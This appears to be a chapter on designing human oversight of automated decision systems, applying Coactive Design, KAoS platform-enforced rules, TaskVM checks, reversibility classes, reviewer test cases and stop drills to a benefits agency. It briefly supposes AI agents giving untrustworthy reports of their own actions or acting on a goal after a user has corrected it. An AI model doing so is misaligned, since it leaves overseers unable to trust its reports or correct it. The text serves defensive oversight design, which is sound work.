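An engineer who knows that a reviewer needs "access" and "power" must still work out what to put on the reviewer's screen. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) gives a method for doing this for people and robots, and it can be applied to other systems. The method is based on three requirements: each party must be able to observe what matters about the other's state and knowledge, predict the other's actions well enough to plan around them, and direct the other's behaviour.

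The designer fills in a table as follows:

1. Split the job into small tasks, and list the knowledge, skills and abilities that each one requires.
2. List the possible arrangements, such as the robot doing a task with a person's help, or the person doing it with the robot's help.
3. Rate whether the party doing the task can do it reliably, unreliably, only in part or not at all.
4. Rate whether the other party's help would be essential, would make the task more reliable, would make it faster or is impossible.
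5. Choose which arrangements to support, and work out what each party must then observe, predict and direct.
6. Build the controls, then go through the table again, because one change can remove help that another task depends on.

Their simplest example is a robot that can steer around obstacles but can't reliably judge whether it could drive through one, such as a patch of tall grass. A person can judge this better, but her judgement helps only if she sees the obstacle, the robot asks her before it proceeds, and her answer changes its route.

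Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 contest in which teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot. To make the robot pick up a hose, they first recorded a successful attempt and had the robot replay it as a script. The script kept failing because the robot couldn't detect whether it had gripped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. They then let the operator watch the script one step at a time, but she still had to abandon it whenever the hand was in the wrong place. In the final version, she could also change, repeat or skip a step.

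The team ran about 50 scripts in the contest's five hose tasks. Only half ran without intervention, and eight failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered from all eight. It won the contest with 52 points, and the runner-up among the 26 teams scored 39. This is encouraging, but we can't tell from one team's victory how much the design method contributed, because its robot may simply have walked better.

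Their table also showed where a person could not help. Signals took at least half a second to reach the robot, too long for an operator to stop it from losing its balance, so the team put a lot of effort into making its walking software reliable. When nobody can intervene in time, the system has to be competent enough to manage alone.

In the benefits office, one task is deciding whether the tax record and the declared income cover the same weeks. The system can compare dates but can't tell whether an employer reported late. A reviewer often can, if she sees the dates next to the payslips. She has to be able to predict that the payment will continue until she decides. Her decision also has to stop the system from flagging the same record again next month. Otherwise she will be like the Lion Air pilots, whose corrections lasted only until the software started again.

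The method does little to assess whose interests a system serves. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* extends it to include whether each party is competent and willing to do its part, which comes closer to covering benevolence. But willingness is harder to rate than lifting capacity, and a willing party may still serve someone else's interests.

### Limits that an agent cannot lift

A reviewer can't protect anyone if the system acts before she sees the case. KAoS, a software-agent control framework that helped give rise to the four dimensions, addresses this by enforcing rules from outside the agent.

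In *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services*, Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues (2003) contrast these rules with norms that an agent learns or adopts for itself. The platform the agent runs on enforces the rules, so the agent doesn't have to agree to them or even know about them. Where possible, the platform blocks a forbidden action instead of punishing the agent afterwards.

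Some KAoS rules permit or forbid an action, and others require an action or waive that requirement. In one military experiment, a rule barred the agents of one headquarters from sending unencrypted messages to anyone outside it. Rules can conflict, as when one requires an agent to report its position and another forbids it to transmit. KAoS checks for such conflicts and resolves them in favour of the higher-priority rule.

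The benefits agency could build similar rules into its payment software, which is separate from the system that flags payments:

- It refuses to reduce a payment until two weeks after the claimant has received a notice.
- It withholds only the disputed amount, unless a reviewer has approved a full suspension.
- It accepts no more than 500 reductions a day, and alerts the systemic overseer if the flagging system attempts more.

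A faulty update that flagged 5,000 families would then run into the daily limit whether or not anyone was watching.

Outside limits cover only actions that pass through the platform, and only harms that somebody has foreseen. They also depend on the judgment of the people who can change them. A manager under pressure to save money could quickly raise the daily limit to 5,000, so a change like that should need a second person's approval.

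Yang and colleagues add two useful mechanisms in TaskVM, their interface for supervising AI agents. After the agent acts, a separate checker looks at the screen to see whether everything the user marked as off limits is unchanged, so the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report. When the user pauses a task and changes its goal, TaskVM also discards any action the agent was still preparing under the old goal. Otherwise, the agent could still act on the old goal just after the user thought she had corrected it.

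In automated tests, TaskVM met every requirement in 21 of 36 tasks, compared with 18 and 17 for two ordinary agent designs, and took more than twice as long as either. The improvement is small enough to be due to chance. The checker also used the same language model as the agent, so it could make the same mistakes.

### Which actions can wait

Limits matter most for actions that can't be undone. TaskVM sorts actions into reversible, compensatable (a second action can make up for the first) and irreversible. An agency can use the same categories to decide which actions need a person's approval beforehand and which mistakes it can safely correct later.

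In a benefits office, the class of an action can change with time. A flag on a family's file is reversible, because a reviewer can remove it before the family notices anything. Once the family has gone without a payment, the agency can only compensate, by sending the money late and perhaps covering a bank charge. If the family has lost its home by then, the agency can't undo that loss.

The class can therefore be partly a design choice. If the agency waits two weeks before reducing a payment, the action stays reversible during that time. The delay gives a reviewer far more time for the five intervals of an intervention, from noticing a problem to the system's response, than she could gain by working faster.

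Delaying a decision is sometimes unkind or impossible. A trading system can't hold its orders for two weeks, and a hospital can't hold back a diagnosis that a patient needs tonight. Delay suits decisions that take away something a person already has, when the organisation can tolerate being wrong for a while.

### Four hundred flags a day

The agency could ask its reviewers to work through all 400 flags, but there is some evidence of how that would feel. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran workshops with four small groups of psychologists and computer scientists. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer.

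Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for undeserved marks where they knew the AI was weak, or concentrating on borderline cases. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to mark, so overseers may not choose the cases that most need checking.

Faas and colleagues drew four requirements from the discussions. Overseers wanted to be clear about their role and tasks, understand what the AI can do and how it decides, contribute something meaningful, and exchange views with other overseers and with the AI. These results are better evidence of how overseers experience the work than of which method finds the most errors. That experience matters because a bored or resentful reviewer is unlikely to keep her self-control and fitting intentions for long.

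Here is one design for the agency, with invented numbers. Of the 400 daily flags, 300 concern people with steady pay, and six of those are wrong. The other 100 concern people paid by the hour, and 30 of those are wrong. A reviewer who sees the relevant figures side by side needs two minutes to check a steady earner's flag and 12 to check an hourly worker's.

Checking everything on the first day would take 1,800 minutes, or 30 hours, so the agency could do it by hiring a fifth reviewer. But suppose that in 20 of the 30 wrong flags on hourly workers, the tax record is out of date and nothing in the file proves it yet. Even if the five reviewers never made a mistake, they would find only the other 16 wrong flags, and 20 families would still be without their money. The reviewers could restore every payment that depends on an old record, but they would then also restore many that the agency was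 right to stop.

Now suppose that the agency sends each claimant a notice, keeps paying for two weeks, and repeats the comparison when a newer tax record arrives. The new records clear those 20 families without any reviewer. The notice prompts 40 of the steady earners to dispute their flags, including four of the six whose flags are wrong. The four reviewers can then divide their day like this:

| Work | Files | Minutes each | Total minutes |
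|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly workers who are still flagged | 80 | 12 | 960 |
| Steady earners who dispute the flag | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Random sample of the other steady earners | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Test cases with known answers | 8 | 12 | 96 |
| Discussing difficult files | | | 64 |
| All work | | | 1,440 |

If the reviewers miss one in five of the errors in the files they open, four or five families a day will wrongly lose money, compared with 20 under the five perfect reviewers. The delay protects more people than the extra speed because it brings in evidence that wasn't available on the first day.

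The delay gives the agency more time only because some flags disappear and claimants' replies show which of the others need attention. Without these effects, 400 flags would still come due every working day after the first two weeks, and the average would still be 3.6 minutes per flag. If new tax records took two months to arrive, a two-week delay would help far fewer hourly workers, and the agency would do better not to flag payments based on old records at all.

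The delay also costs money. If the 364 correct flags involve an average overpayment of 60 euros a fortnight, the agency pays out nearly 22,000 euros more for each day's flags. In return, about 16 more families keep a payment of perhaps 500 euros each, which totals only 8,000 euros. The argument for waiting is that the agency can reclaim most of an overpayment in small instalments from later payments, while a family may not recover from an eviction.

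Each dimension adds something to the design:

| Dimension | What the agency needs to do |
|---|---|
| Competence | Measure errors separately for steady earners and hourly workers, and repeat the comparison when new records arrive |
| Benevolence | Drop a disputed flag if no reviewer reaches it in time, and reward nobody for savings |
| Understandability | Show reviewers and claimants the two conflicting figures and the dates they cover |
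| Directability | Let reviewers restore a payment the same day and block repeat flags, and let an overseer suspend all flagging |

The rule about disputed flags matters because every system needs a default for cases nobody has dealt with. Robodebt treated these cases as debts by default. If disputed flags lapse instead, a backlog costs the agency money, which gives it a reason to employ enough reviewers.

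The design is weakest for steady earners who don't reply. Each day, the agency would reduce payments to 200 of them without anyone opening their files, and some will be ill or will have misunderstood the notice. Under the GDPR, these reductions would probably count as solely automated decisions, so the agency would need a law that authorises them and provides safeguards. The limit on how much the software may withhold reduces the harm from each mistake. The agency could also have someone open all 200 files, which would take about 400 minutes a day, slightly more than one extra reviewer's time.

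### Planted errors and stop drills

The estimate that reviewers miss one error in five is a guess until the agency tests the reviewers. To do this, it can take old cases whose outcomes are now certain, change the names, and mix them into the daily work, much as Anthropic planted a dangerous command among its testers' approval requests.

Half of the test cases should contain a wrong flag and half a correct one, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. With two test cases a day, each reviewer would see 40 of each kind in 40 working days. If she rejects 30 of the 40 wrong flags, her true rejection rate for such flags is probably between 60% and 86%. That range is too wide to rank her against a colleague, but it is good enough to show whether the team catches most errors or hardly any.

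Suppose she also rejects four of the 40 correct flags. She is then 7.5 times as likely to reject a wrong flag as a correct one. Among the hourly workers' files that reach the reviewers, 70 flags are correct and 10 are wrong, so her ratio must be above seven to reduce the number of errors, and it only just is. She does more good than this suggests if a wrongful reduction is worse than an overpayment, but the agency now knows that it could improve results by helping her recognise correct flags.

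Tests of this kind can overstate how well reviewers perform. Reviewers who know that some files are tests may read all of them more carefully, which is welcome, but they may also learn to recognise the tests. Old cases with settled outcomes are probably also easier than new ones. The agency should therefore compare the test results with what later tax records show about real cases.

Tests can also train reviewers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* cites research in which people who saw a system's errors during training were better at spotting them later. For tests to have this effect, reviewers need to learn the correct answer soon after they decide, and to know that failing a test won't count against them in their next appraisal.

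A stop drill tests directability for the whole system. Someone sends the systemic overseer a realistic warning, such as that flags have tripled since the morning, and measures the time until no further payment can change. The drill might show that she switches off the flagging within four minutes but can't stop the day's payments, because the payment software sent its daily file to the bank an hour earlier. A second drill at a different time of day could show whether moving the bank file to the evening solves the problem.

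### Systems too fast or too good to check

For some systems, people can't follow or reliably judge the decisions they are meant to oversee. A person can't follow thousands of agents that act many times a second, and a physician who is less accurate than a diagnostic system will often be wrong when she disagrees with it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* says that real-time oversight may be infeasible when many agents interact, and suggests that such systems may need guardrails before they are deployed.

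People can instead supervise the limits on a system and samples of its work. The two guard against different errors. Suppose an agent makes 50,000 changes a day to claimants' records, and an overseer checks 500 of them at random. If 1% of the changes contain a small mistake, she can expect to find five each day and will soon see a pattern. If five of the 50,000 changes are disastrous, she has only about a 5% chance of finding even one. Rare disasters therefore need limits, such as a rule that the agent can't delete a record, while sampling is better for frequent small errors that nobody anticipated.

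An overseer can also learn from a sample of decisions when the system is better than she is, provided that she judges it by results. For example, she can wait for claimants' next tax records and count how often the software predicted their income correctly. This is slow, and it fails when a decision prevents anyone from observing the result, as when a judge detains someone and nobody learns whether that person would have returned to court.

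Another option is to give the person fewer answers to choose from. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* describes systems that propose a set of answers with a chosen probability, such as 95%, of containing the right one. If the set has only one answer, the system acts on it. Otherwise a person chooses from the set, which has made the joint decisions more accurate in some tasks. A physician could use what she knows about a patient to choose among three diagnoses instead of hundreds. But the 95% is an average over many patients, so the right answer may be missing much more often for unusual ones. The physician therefore needs to be free to look outside the set.

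These methods shift the need for trust from individual decisions to the people who set the limits, choose the samples and act on the results. In the benefits agency, those people might all answer to a director who has promised savings. If the weekly sample showed that one in ten reductions was wrong, the director could shorten the notice period anyway, or stop the sampling. The agency could guard against this by sending the results directly to an outside auditor, and by letting a tribunal suspend the flagging until the agency has corrected the fault.
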